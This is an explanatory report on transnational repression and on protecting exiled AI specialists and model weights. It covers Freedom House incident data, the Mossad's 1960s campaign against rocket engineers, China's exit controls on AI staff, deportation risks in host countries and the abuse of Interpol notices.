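# Protecting exiled technologists, dissidents and AI model weights from transnational repression

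## What transnational repression is and how it is counted

Transnational repression is an attempt by a state, or people acting for it, to silence, punish or bring back people who have left its territory. Its targets are mostly political exiles, journalists, former officials and members of persecuted minorities. The methods range from threatening text messages to murder. The state the exile left is called the origin state, and the country where the exile now lives is the host state. The host state's police, courts and immigration officers can protect the exile, but they can also help the origin state, sometimes without knowing it.

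*Out of Sight, Not Out of Reach* (Schenkkan and Linzer, 2021), the first global survey of transnational repression, sorts the methods into four groups. An origin state may attack an exile directly. It may induce another government to detain or deport the exile. It may cancel or refuse to renew a passport, which strands the exile or forces a visit to a consulate. Or it may threaten the exile from within its own borders. *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds a newer method that worries some observers, the misuse of anti-money-laundering rules to make banks close an exile's accounts.

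Threats from a distance are much more common than other methods, and they take two main forms. Coercion by proxy means pressuring an exile by threatening or punishing relatives, friends or colleagues still within the origin state's reach. Schenkkan and Linzer describe a Uyghur woman in Canada whose family went into a labour camp in China. After their release, they phoned to warn her to keep quiet while an official looked on. Digital transnational repression is a state's use of hacking, online monitoring, tracking, harassment or impersonation to repress exiles.

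Digital repression is harmful in itself and can also help prepare a physical attack. Ronald Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates the hacking of activists. His testimony to a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee, *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (2026), describes how data on a person's home and movements can help someone plan an assault or a kidnapping. In 2018 the Citizen Lab discovered that someone had hacked the phone of Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in London, with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. In January 2026 England's High Court awarded him over £3 million against Saudi Arabia, having found evidence of the hacking and of a later physical attack on him in London. The order of events does not prove that the attackers used data from the phone, but the case shows why people protecting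 dissidents should treat a hacked phone as a risk to physical safety as well as privacy.

Definitions of transnational repression differ in ways that matter for technologists. The UN human rights office's definition, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, covers acts by a state or its proxy against dissent, criticism or human rights advocacy expressed from outside that state's territory. It does not clearly cover an engineer who left quietly and whom the origin state wants back for what the engineer knows. Freedom House, a US non-profit that researches political freedom, recommends a definition in which the victim has a national connection to the origin state. That would leave out a foreign colleague who helps the engineer and draws the same attention. Anyone protecting a mixed group of exiles and local staff has to plan for both kinds of people.

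### Freedom House's count

Most figures on transnational repression come from a single database, which Freedom House first published in 2021 and has extended every year since. The April 2026 edition, *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), reports 1,375 direct physical incidents between 2014 and 2025, committed by at least 54 origin states. Of these, 126 took place in 2025, including 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations. The remaining 29 fall into all other categories, such as killings, assaults and abductions. Southeast Asia and East Africa together had 69 of the 2025 incidents, Europe had 14 and the Americas had 10.

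The ten governments with the most incidents since 2014 account for over 70 per cent of the total. China accounts for 319 incidents, Turkey for 160, Russia for 100 and Tajikistan for 94.

Under the coding rules in Freedom House's *Transnational Repression* (2022), a detention counts if it lasted more than 12 hours and the origin state asked for it. A deportation counts as unlawful if the authorities violated due process and the person was at risk of persecution on return. Coders then give each case two scores from 0 to 3. The first rates the source, with 3 for a court ruling or a UN document and 0 for a social media post. The second rates how likely it is that the origin state was responsible. A case gets one point if there is a known campaign against the person or their group, one if the state has a clear political motive, and one if it has a clear means of doing what happened. Freedom House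 drops any case that scores 0 on either scale.

The count requires stronger evidence that an incident happened than that a state was behind it, for which one "yes" out of three is enough. This is defensible because states hide their involvement, but it means that an entry is not necessarily a proven state operation.

In its database, Freedom House uses "host country" to mean the country where an incident happened, which may not be where the exile lives. In *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression*, Freedom House found that 369 of 1,219 incidents from 2014 to 2024 targeted people in transit. If an exile is targeted while changing planes, the incident is recorded under the country where the airport is, even if the exile is safe at home.

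### What the count leaves out

The total excludes hacking, online threats and pressure on relatives. Schenkkan and Linzer explain that threats from a distance are so widespread that measuring them is practically impossible. Freedom House instead recorded whether each state used each tactic. Of the 31 states the 2021 survey linked to physical attacks, 25 also practised coercion by proxy and at least 17 used spyware abroad. These are minimum figures, and they do not show how many people each state targeted.

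The counts also exclude some physical cases. The 2021 survey left out "pushbacks", in which a country expels migrants without due process but the origin state is not explicitly involved. It also excluded from China's tally some 86 Uyghurs whom Egypt may have deported, because the information was not public. In the 2026 edition, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan omit people whose fate after deportation from the United States they could not establish. They do not normally count immigration detention that ends without deportation, unless there is evidence that a foreign government requested the detention.

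Some cases are never reported. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026) says the incidents it records are probably a "small fraction" of the total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democracies Are Scrambling to Respond as Transnational Repression Worsens* estimates at least ten unreported cases for every reported one. That estimate is an impression formed from talking to targets, and it seems to include verbal threats from embassy staff, which Freedom House would not count even if it knew of them. For both reasons, Freedom House's 1,375 incidents cannot simply be multiplied by ten to estimate the total.

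The database also has no label for scientists or engineers, which is a gap for anyone trying to protect AI specialists. Its coders record whether a target was an activist, a human rights defender, a journalist, a refugee, an asylum seeker or a "former insider", a label for fallen officials, business figures and high-ranking defectors. The database does not include the number of exiles at risk either, so nobody can calculate a person's chance of being attacked from its data.

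### Whether the practice is growing

Yearly figures do not support the Council on Foreign Relations article's description of transnational repression as "skyrocketing". The 2023 figures come from Freedom House's *Insecure Leaders Threaten Dissent Abroad* (2024), and the 2024 figures come from its *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression*.

| Year of the incidents | New incidents, as first published | Governments active that year | Running total since 2014 |
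|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 1,034 |
| 2024 | 160 | 23 | 1,219 |
| 2025 | 126 | 30 | 1,375 |

Recorded incidents fell by about a fifth in 2025, but it would be hasty to conclude that the practice shrank or that it grew. The running total rose by 25 more than the number of new incidents in the 2024 edition, and by 30 more in the 2025 edition. Freedom House evidently keeps finding older cases, so its figure for the latest year is always likely to be too low.

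Mass events distort the comparison further. Of the 160 incidents in 2024, 73 came from events that targeted three or more people at once. The largest was the abduction of 36 Ugandan activists in Kenya. In February 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China. Freedom House appears to count each person as a separate incident, since its coding sheet has a field for the individual's name and China's total rose from 272 to 319 that year. If so, this one event accounts for 40 of the 48 unlawful deportations in 2025. Excluding the mass events from 2024 and the 40 Uyghurs from 2025 would leave 87 incidents in 2024 and at most 86 in 2025.

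The count of origin states is cumulative, so its rise from 31 in the 2021 survey to 54 now does not show that the practice is growing. The number of governments active in a single year went from 25 to 23 to 30, which may be the start of a rise or may be noise. In a note to *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025), Nate Schenkkan, who led the first survey, declines to claim an increase, because governments, journalists and campaigners now pay the subject far more attention and so find more cases. The evidence supports saying that the practice is widespread, that many kinds of government engage in it and that it has not gone away, but it is not enough to establish a growth rate.

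### Why so many states do it

Schenkkan and Linzer borrow a simple scheme from Yossi Shain's 1989 book *The Frontier of Loyalty*, in which a regime's decision to go after its exiles depends on how threatening it thinks they are, its means of reaching them, and the consequences it expects for trying. Schenkkan's later account of the causes of transnational repression can be read as arguing that regimes now feel more threatened by exiles, can reach them more easily, and expect milder consequences.

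Cheap communications have made exiles a greater threat to the governments they fled and easier for those governments to target. An exile who once had to smuggle pamphlets can now address the whole home country from a phone, but the phone also exposes the exile to surveillance. Watching dissidents abroad used to take specialists, and an intelligence service could follow only a limited number of people. Schenkkan argues that even a poor state can now monitor dissidents at scale with basic tools for collecting and sorting data, and expects AI to widen the advantage of states over small groups.

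States can buy surveillance tools they cannot build themselves. At least 74 countries contracted with private companies for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, according to a US intelligence assessment cited by the Congressional Research Service. States can also hire people to spy for them. Schenkkan points to a group of Bulgarians in Britain who were sentenced to prison for spying on Russian exiles and journalists for handlers who directed them remotely. Such recruits are less skilled than trained officers, but they are cheap, deniable and easy to replace.

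Governments that pursue exiles rarely face serious consequences, even after a killing as notorious as that of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Schenkkan calls this impunity. Since 1981, US law has banned arms sales to any country that the president determines to be engaged in a consistent pattern of intimidating or harassing people in the United States, but by October 2023 no president had ever invoked the ban, according to the Government Accountability Office. The officials who pay for plots against exiles mostly avoid prison. The people they hire in the host state run a real risk of it, and a US court has sentenced two men to 25 years each for a murder-for-hire plot against a journalist on Iran's behalf.

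The remaining cause is cooperation between governments, for which the database provides the most direct evidence. Host states helped in 780 of the 1,219 incidents up to 2024, or 64 per cent. In some cases, friendly autocracies deliberately trade dissidents. In others, democracies' immigration systems accept an origin state's accusations without enough checking, which Schenkkan argues the political turn against migrants has made easier. Technology may well be just as strong a cause, but the database cannot show this because Freedom House does not count hacking. The evidence for it comes from forensic investigations of particular phones and campaigns.

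### How it differs from foreign interference

Governments often file transnational repression under foreign interference, the heading for election meddling and for espionage against state agencies. Deibert separates the two by their target. In foreign interference one government acts against another. In transnational repression the target is a person, and the pursuing state may not care which country that person lives in, except in judging the diplomatic price of being caught. (Deibert allows that one might still class it as a special kind of interference.)

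Labelling transnational repression as foreign interference affects what help an exile gets. Security agencies handle foreign interference, and they work in secret and want information. Some victims the Citizen Lab interviewed felt that their host country's security service officers treated them as potential sources rather than as people in need of help. The European Parliament's *Countering transnational repression* (2026) places the practice within a broader strategy of interference against EU states, but warns that handling it primarily as a security matter can leave the affected people poorly protected.

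Deibert's distinction is harder to apply to exiles who hold valuable AI files. A state that threatens an engineer's parents is repressing a person, but if it does so to obtain a file that the host state also regards as a strategic asset, the threat is espionage as well. These exiles can probably expect more attention from security agencies than an exiled poet would, and they have more reason to ask whose interests that attention serves.

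### Model weights, computing power and the offshore reserve

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on vast quantities of text or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until its answers improve. Training a leading model takes buildings full of specialised chips and the electricity and cooling to run them. Running the finished model takes far less computing power, so anyone who copies the weights can use the model without paying to train it, and needs only enough chips to run it.

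Model weights are easier to steal than a data centre but harder to destroy. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and the owner can hide a spare copy. A data centre sits at a known address, draws power from a local grid and operates under the host state's law. The specialists who know how to use both cannot be copied, and they can be threatened through their families.

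An offshore reserve would keep AI specialists, computing power and model weights together outside a state whose rulers have entrenched themselves, to help end their rule. Rulers have always needed many people to obey them, including police, censors and clerks, and those people can refuse. If AI did part of their work, their refusal would matter less. An opposition without comparable AI might then have little chance of succeeding from inside the country. A reserve abroad would keep some AI capability out of the rulers' hands.

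The idea is speculative, and there are serious objections to it. A private group that holds powerful AI in order to bring down a government needs oversight. Its purpose would also make it easier for the origin state to accuse its members of terrorism or extremism. Targets faced such accusations in more than 46 per cent of the incidents that Freedom House recorded up to 2024. The grounds were often thin, but members of a reserve really would be working to remove a regime. Host governments might find it awkward to shelter them.

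In Shain's terms, a reserve would increase the threat that rulers see in their exiles, and the rulers' own AI would increase their means of reaching them. Defenders can still influence the remaining factor, cost, by making each attempt more expensive, more likely to fail and more likely to bring consequences. The practical question is whether they can do this well enough to keep such people and files safe once the pursuing state has strong AI, and what that would require.

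## Working out which technologists are in danger, and from whom

Protection costs money and restricts people's lives, so a group of exiles cannot give every member the most it could buy, and someone has to decide who needs what. The usual tool is a threat assessment, a written judgement of who might attack a person, why, by what means and with what chance of success. It relies mainly on four questions, which the assessor should answer for each member of the group, and separately for each state that has a reason to act, because the origin state may not be the only one.

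### Four questions about each person

The assessor should begin with what the state wants, because the aim shapes the method. If the state wants silence, it succeeds when the exile stops speaking, whether from fear, exhaustion or death. If it wants the exile back, it has to get them deported, abduct them or lure them home. If it wants information, it gains most when the exile never notices the theft. If it wants the exile's skills, it needs them alive and at least grudgingly cooperative. If it wants only to deny those skills to others, it could imprison the exile, kill them or get them to resign.

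One tactic can serve several aims. *Authoritarian reach and democratic response* (Kolga, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes informants who join exile groups to identify their backers, safe houses and vulnerable relatives. It also describes offers of amnesty that coax out an exile's address or travel plans, or end in detention when the exile goes home. An exile who turns down such an offer may already have revealed their address or travel plans to the state.

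The next question is what the state can do where the exile lives. It may have its own hackers, buy spyware, hire contractors or run agents in the host country. The best evidence is what it has already done to similar people there. A lack of known cases is weak reassurance, since states hide these operations.

The assessor should next consider what leverage the state has over the technologist in their home country. Relatives matter most, but officials can also use property, a pension or a passport that needs renewing. The assessor should note where each close relative lives and whether the state employs them.

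The remaining question is how well known the exile is to the public and to the state, two things people often confuse. Fame gives a state a reason to act, but it also puts the exile in touch with journalists, lawyers and police who would notice a disappearance. An exile known only to the state is still at risk but lacks these contacts.

The answers go out of date. A new job, a new password or a change in the origin state's law can alter them overnight.

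### How a technologist differs from a well-known dissident

Like the UN definition and Freedom House's database, some advice to host states overlooks politically inactive engineers. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues, 2026), which advises Canada's refugee board on Chinese monitoring, defines targets by persecuted community or political activity. An intake form built on that definition would rate an engineer who never signed a petition as low risk.

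The origin state can find an engineer who has never signed a petition by asking a former employer there for its records. The employer has a personnel file, a list of projects and the names of colleagues, and may have the parents' address. Keeping quiet therefore does little to hide the engineer from the state, though it does hide them from the press.

A state can silence a critic by killing them, but it needs an engineer alive to explain how a model was trained. It should therefore be more likely to use job offers, pressure or abduction against engineers than against critics, and less likely to murder them, unless it aims to keep their knowledge from others.

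Finally, a technologist may be targeted for what they can access, even if they are not important in any other way. Whoever administers a group's servers can open its files, and an attacker who obtains that access needs neither the administrator's talent nor their willing help.

The argument so far is based on incentives. The pursuit of exiled AI specialists for their skills is poorly documented, so the best test of the argument is an older case involving rockets.

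### Operation Damocles

In 1962 and 1963 Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, ran a campaign against German engineers who were building missiles for Egypt. The engineers were not exiles, since they had taken well-paid jobs abroad and could go home whenever they liked. The threat came from a third country that feared their work, not from their own state. The case resembles what a state might do to keep skills out of a rival's hands, but it has little bearing on how states silence critics.

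The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Ronen Bergman's 2018 history of Israeli assassinations, explains why the Mossad targeted scientists working on Egypt's missiles. Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke moved to Egypt in late 1961 and recruited about 35 experienced Germans. In August 1962 the Mossad obtained an order from Pilz for materials for 900 missiles, through a Swiss EgyptAir employee in Zurich who let Mossad officers open Egyptian mailbags twice a week. The missiles' guidance systems barely worked, so Egypt could not begin mass production without the Germans. Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, planned to kidnap or kill them.

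Harel's officers could not find Pilz. Harel then turned to Hans Krug, who had stayed in Munich to run the group's European front company. A man phoned Krug at home, said he was calling on behalf of an Egyptian officer Krug knew well, and offered a profitable deal that they could not discuss at the office. The next day Krug went with him to a villa, where three operatives overpowered him before smuggling him to Israel. Over months of interrogation, he told the Mossad so much about the project that it wrote of an "intelligence encyclopedia", and he offered to go back to Munich as its agent. Once the interrogators believed he had nothing more to tell, Harel had him shot.

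This case should worry an assessor because the Mossad took Krug, whom it could reach, rather than the man it most wanted, and kept him alive only while he was useful. A technologist's value to a pursuer is therefore at best a temporary protection. The Mossad also sent a double around South America with papers in Krug's name, to suggest that he had run off with the money. Colleagues may be too quick to believe that a missing engineer has defected.

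The campaign put office staff and relatives at risk as well as senior scientists. Publishers Weekly's *Operation Damocles*, a review of Roger Howard's history of the affair, lists letter bombs, break-ins at rocket-fuel laboratories, assassinations and warnings passed through officials in Bonn. A letter bomb injures whoever opens the post, which in an office is often a secretary. Early in 1963 two men, one of them Israeli, threatened Goercke's daughter in Switzerland to make her father give up his work, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt*. Switzerland convicted and expelled them. The same dispatch reports that Goercke was among at least five experts going home, but it does not establish that he left because of the threat.

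In March 1963, the Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, effectively ended the campaign by demanding Harel's resignation over it. According to press reports of the time, about 500 German scientists, engineers and technicians were still working on Egypt's weapons programmes, including aircraft and rockets, in late 1964, although some accounts say the Germans had left by the end of 1963. About 125 of them planned to leave when their contracts ran out that December, but more than 120 newcomers had replaced them within weeks, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt*.

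The larger losses came in 1965. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo* counts at least 80 returns in five months. According to the agency's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts*, Pilz left secretly, and after that no German held a senior post in the missile programme. Its *German Rocket Experts Reported Supervised by Americans in Egypt* reports that about 20 or 25 German engineers and technicians stayed on. These figures overlap and count different groups, so they should not be added together.

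More of the engineers seem to have left Egypt for better pay than because of the bombings. The West German government and its allies were quietly offering them better-paid work elsewhere, according to unconfirmed reports in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay*. Egypt was also short of hard currency for salaries, and its quarrel with Bonn over Israel had lowered morale. The violence may have mattered indirectly, by making the Germans' presence a diplomatic embarrassment that Bonn was willing to pay to end. Nobody can separate these causes with confidence, and *Agenten Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahle* (2016), a study of the Austrians in Egypt's arms programme, warns that historians have only partly researched the German contribution.

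The inducements matter as much to an assessor as the abduction. A state that wants to empty an offshore reserve might do better with good salaries and a promise of forgiveness than with threats, particularly if the reserve pays badly. But the Germans had a safe home to return to, while an exile who accepts the same offer returns to the control of the state that made it.

### Which AI staff governments already stop from leaving

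Exit controls are one of the few public signs of whom a government considers too valuable to lose. China's controls on AI staff are the best documented. They began as advice and became law in under two years.

In 2025 Chinese officials warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal technical secrets, or that Washington would detain them as leverage in negotiations. By May 2026 top AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). China had long held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state companies, but extending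 controls to private AI firms was new. It was unclear whether seniority or role decided who was covered, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the passport requirement as effectively an informal exit ban without judicial review.

The controls reached families in September 2026. Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval for even a short trip abroad, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. This is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it covers every restricted specialist's family. Bloomberg's sources expect the list to grow, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026), which adds that ambitious specialists may have to choose early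 in their careers between staying and leaving. The reported purpose is to keep technology from leaking, but the controls also make specialists who do get out more likely to leave close family behind, which gives the state leverage over them.

Written law followed on 15 September, when new border rules from China's cabinet, the State Council, took effect. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, sets out the grounds on which officials may stop a citizen from leaving:

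| Ground | Length of the ban |
|---|---|
| Obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally, where the person has served administrative detention for it | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security or interests | Six months to three years after the person returns |
| Breaking export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | No fixed limit |

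The authorities must normally give written reasons for a ban, but they may tell the person nothing if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Some people will presumably learn of a ban only at the airport. China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech* (2026). That offers little reassurance to exiles whose activism the authorities already regard as a crime. An exile who went home for a funeral could be barred from leaving for three years under the ban for activity abroad.

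According to CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese trade-control centre, Chinese officials checking a traveller's identity and reasons for travel may demand electronic data, and the traveller must cooperate. A mother who visits her exiled son may therefore have to show an officer their messages. Officials may also stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or if another law bars their exit, so an exile with a new passport may still be unable to leave.

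Moving a company abroad does not protect its staff from their home government either. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, was based in Singapore when the American company Meta tried to buy it. In March 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly barred its chief executive from leaving China, and in April they blocked the sale. The leaders of an offshore reserve could likewise be barred from leaving if they visited their home country, wherever the reserve was registered.

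### Where leading AI researchers come from

Analysts estimate how many AI researchers a state could pressure through their relatives. No register of those relatives exists, so analysts use the country where a researcher earned a first degree as a proxy. They apply it to authors at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference.

In March 2026 The Economist published the latest count, based on a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference. About half of the authors had begun their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. American institutions employed about 32 per cent of all the authors. Roughly 35 per cent of that group had a first degree from China, and about the same share had one from America. Some 11 per cent of the sample, or around 440 people, therefore worked for an American institution and had a Chinese first degree. The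 conference accepted 5,290 papers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Scaling up the sample to that total gives a little under 4,000 such people, though the true number is lower because many researchers sign several papers.

The share of technologists in the United States whose first degree is from China rose from 27 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2022. The small drop since then could easily be noise.

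Few of these people are about to leave. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, six were still in training and the rest were split almost evenly between companies and professorships. Many of them have presumably gained seniority since 2019, and with it access to more valuable systems.

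The proxy misses people who left China as schoolchildren and still have grandparents there, and it includes people whose whole family has emigrated. Conference authors may also differ from the staff of secretive companies. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a group that included marketing and design staff, had a degree from a Chinese institution, but a leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China.

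These figures measure how many people may have relatives within China's reach, not how many China has pressured or how many would give in. Treating origin as a sign of disloyalty has already done damage. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of American indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed, and cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identify as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. People who expect suspicion will hesitate to report a threatening call from home, which is the information their protectors most need. An exile group does better to ask every member the same questions about family, whatever their passport.

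### Three invented people

Suppose an exile group in a European city keeps a copy of a valuable model's weights. The origin state buys spyware and threatens exiles' relatives, but is not known to have killed anyone in the host country. This month, the group can afford to improve protection for only one of three candidates.

| | Famous critic | Unknown engineer | Systems administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
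| What the state wants | Silence | Skills and information, or to deny them to others | Access to the group's files |
| Likely means | Spyware, harassment, perhaps hired violence | Pressure through parents, a job offer, a lure abroad | A bribe, a false identity, a hacked laptop |
| Hold at home | Weak: close family has emigrated | Strong: both parents live on state pensions | None: born in the host state |
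| Visibility | High to everyone | Low to the public, high to the state | Low until the state studies the group |
| Present protection | Police contact, lawyer, hardened phone | None | None |

The critic already has protection, and another month's money would add little to it. Most people would still choose the critic, and they would probably be right if the risk of violence were all that mattered.

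The administrator should come first, because the administrator's account gives access to every member's address, including the critic's, and to the backup of the weights. Judged by a political intake form or a count of relatives, the risk would look close to nil, since this person has no political past and no family within the state's reach. The administrator is like the airline employee in Zurich, who had no part in the missile project but could open its post. The risk is also easy to reduce. If the group divides the access so that nobody can reach everything alone, the administrator drops to the bottom of the list.

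The engineer comes next, and may well be the first the state contacts. Officials know who the engineer is and where the parents live, and nobody outside would notice a phone call. The engineer needs someone to tell about such a call and a plan agreed beforehand. If the parents emigrated, that leverage would weaken but the engineer's skills would be just as valuable, so the state might more seriously consider a lure or an abduction.

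The critic ranks third for new spending and keeps the protection already in place. But if the critic agreed to speak in a country that hands dissidents back to the origin state, that trip would become the group's most urgent problem until the critic was home.

The finished assessment lists every member's relatives, weaknesses and passwords worth stealing, so an informant would want it. The group should keep it short, store it off the shared server, and let each member see only their own page.

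## Choosing a host country and testing its protection

A threat assessment describes the danger to a person in one place, and moving to another country can change that danger completely. An exile group choosing a host country, or deciding whether to stay in one, needs to know whether that country would send its members home, arrest them at another government's request, notice a plot against them or give them a hearing in court. It makes sense to check first for the harm that is hardest to undo. Exiles who lose a lawsuit lose time and money, but a deportation flight puts them under the origin state's control within a day.

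### Legal status and the risk of removal

The Refugee Convention and the Convention Against Torture forbid states to return people to a country where they risk persecution or torture, a rule known as non-refoulement. But no outside body can stop a deportation when a government ignores the rule. In November 2025 Thailand deported Y Quynh Bdap, an activist from Vietnam's Montagnard minority, to face terrorism charges in Vietnam, although the UN had recognised him as a refugee. The assessor should therefore find out what status the host's own law gives each member, and what it would take for an official to cancel it.

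Rich democracies also return people to danger. In June 2026 Germany deported Asadullo Boboev, a Tajik opposition activist, with his 19-year-old son, and Tajik authorities detained Boboev as soon as he landed. He was the fourth activist since 2023 to be detained immediately in Tajikistan after being deported from Germany, according to CIVICUS Lens, a publication of a global alliance of activist groups.

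AI specialists are more likely to arrive on work visas than as refugees. A visa tied to a job can end with it, so an origin state might threaten someone's right to stay by intimidating their employer. Origin states can also leave exiles without a valid passport. Hong Kong cancelled the passports of several exiled activists in 2024, and Nicaragua has stripped more than 300 critics of their citizenship. Chile and Spain offered the Nicaraguans nationality, but few hosts do this. A group should find out in advance whether its host issues travel documents to people whose own government has cancelled theirs.

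The United States shows how far a host can change in two years. American authorities pioneered many of the measures that Canada and European governments later copied, including police training and coordination between agencies. Congressional Research Service and Deibert describe what has become of them:

| Area | What Washington had built by 2024 | Position since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | An FBI reporting page and prosecutions of people who plot against exiles | Prosecutions continue, but some resources have moved to deportation work |
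| Visa bans | Restrictions on over 100 people linked to repression abroad, or their relatives | A new ban covers Thai officials who helped return Uyghurs to China |
| Intelligence | A section on transnational repression in the 2024 threat assessment | No mention in the 2025 or 2026 assessments |
| Grants | Programmes to document repression and support activists in emergencies | Many terminated in 2025; a new call for research proposals in July 2026 |

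Immigration enforcement has changed most. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan date the shift to 2024, when the US government partly suspended asylum processing at the southern border, and describe a further rise in detentions and deportations in 2025. American officers detained Guan Heng, who had filmed detention centres in Xinjiang, but he was not deported. The United States deported a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter, both of whom Russia promptly arrested. It also put dozens of Iranian asylum seekers on chartered flights to Iran. According to the Iranian American Legal Defense Fund, immigration officers let Iranian consular staff visit the detainees before the flights to persuade them to go back. The Iranian government would have learned from those visits who had sought asylum.

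Deibert calls the United States a "major enabler" of transnational repression. This is a fair warning about its immigration system but too sweeping a description of its prosecutors, who still pursue hired killers. An exile with American citizenship can still expect useful help from the FBI, but one with a pending asylum claim may be safer elsewhere.

### How a Red Notice works and where it fails

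An exile with secure status in their host country can still be arrested on a trip abroad, often because of a Red Notice. Police in one country ask Interpol to circulate this request to locate and provisionally arrest someone. Interpol has 196 member countries but cannot arrest anyone. Its review team, the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, checks the request against Interpol's rules, which forbid political, ethnic and religious persecution. If the request passes, police around the world can see it, and each country decides under its own law whether to act. An exile who thinks a notice is abusive can complain to an appeal body, the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files.

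The task force has 45 staff and receives over 10,000 Red Notices a year, according to Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan. That is more than 220 per employee, or about one every working day, not counting diffusions, the less formal alerts it also reviews. Its rules also require reviewers to assume that a member state's request is reasonable. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to discover when a fraud charge is really about a protest.

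Closer checking has not solved the problem. Interpol added checks on Russian requests after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but leaked documents show that it still approved about 90 per cent of them. When the people named in the requests complained, about half succeeded. Ben Keith and Rhys Davies, barristers who challenge Interpol notices, argue in Red Notice Monitor that this gap is the clearest available measure of the system's mistakes. The success rate shows that requests passed the extra checks and Interpol later had to withdraw them. It does not mean that half of all Russian requests were abusive, because it covers only contested cases, and people with a strong case and a good lawyer are more likely to complain.

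Interpol may take years to cancel a notice, and a successful complaint may not protect someone from extradition proceedings. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aysoltan Niyazova on a Red Notice in 2022, and Polish border guards stopped her on the same notice in September 2025. Interpol invalidated it in February 2026, 24 years after issuing it. Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, two Salvadoran human rights lawyers, faced extradition proceedings in Spain even though Interpol eventually revoked the notices against them as political. Spain later gave them asylum.

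Freedom House linked 11 incidents in 2025 to Interpol. Keith and Davies call this a serious understatement because it misses people who are refused a visa or lose a bank account without learning why. They are surely right that the figure is too low, but nobody outside Interpol can say by how much. Interpol does not publish notices by country. It can place a state under "corrective measures", which range from closer monitoring to suspension of services, but it keeps these secret. Tatlow (2026) reports in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* that even specialist lawyers are unsure whether the measures on Russia still apply. An assessor therefore cannot look up how much Interpol trusts the origin state.

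The Silver Notice, a newer alert, threatens organisations as well as people. It asks other countries to help trace criminal assets. INTERPOL (2026) announced that members voted unanimously to adopt it at a meeting in Hong Kong that began on 30 November 2026. Keith told Tatlow that it has fewer checks than a Red Notice, is easier to obtain and harder to remove, and can lead banks to freeze or close accounts. Removal could take months or years. A group that rents computing power by the month could lose access to its models long before it won its appeal, so it should keep enough money in a second bank to cover a few months' rent.

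### The arrest of Idris Hasan

Idris Hasan, whose official Chinese name is Yidiresi Aishan, is a Uyghur computer engineer. He had lived in Turkey since 2012, worked there as a web designer and activist, and held residency papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morocco arrests exiled Uyghur activist at China's request* (2021). He decided to leave after police in Istanbul began to question him. On 19 July 2021 he flew to Casablanca, where Moroccan police arrested him on a Red Notice requested by China, which accused him of belonging to a terrorist organisation. Tatlow reports that he was on his way to Amsterdam to claim asylum, but according to Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur freed from captivity in Morocco arrives in United States* (2025), he meant to claim it in Morocco. In either case, his Turkish papers did not protect him in Morocco.

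Interpol cancelled the notice in August 2021, after media coverage of the arrest and a review of new information. Hasan stayed in prison because China had by then asked for his extradition. Morocco's extradition agreement with China had taken effect only that January, and this was the first Chinese request Morocco acted on under it (Muller 2023, *The Continued Imprisonment of Idris Hasan*). A Moroccan court approved the extradition in December. Morocco never carried it out but held Hasan for 43 months, until 12 February 2025 (Amnesty International, *Morocco/Western Sahara*). He flew to the United States two days later and now lives in Canada with his wife and children. A UN panel ruled the detention arbitrary, but only after his release (MENA Rights Group, *UN Working Group declares detention of Uyghur asylum seeker in Morocco arbitrary*).

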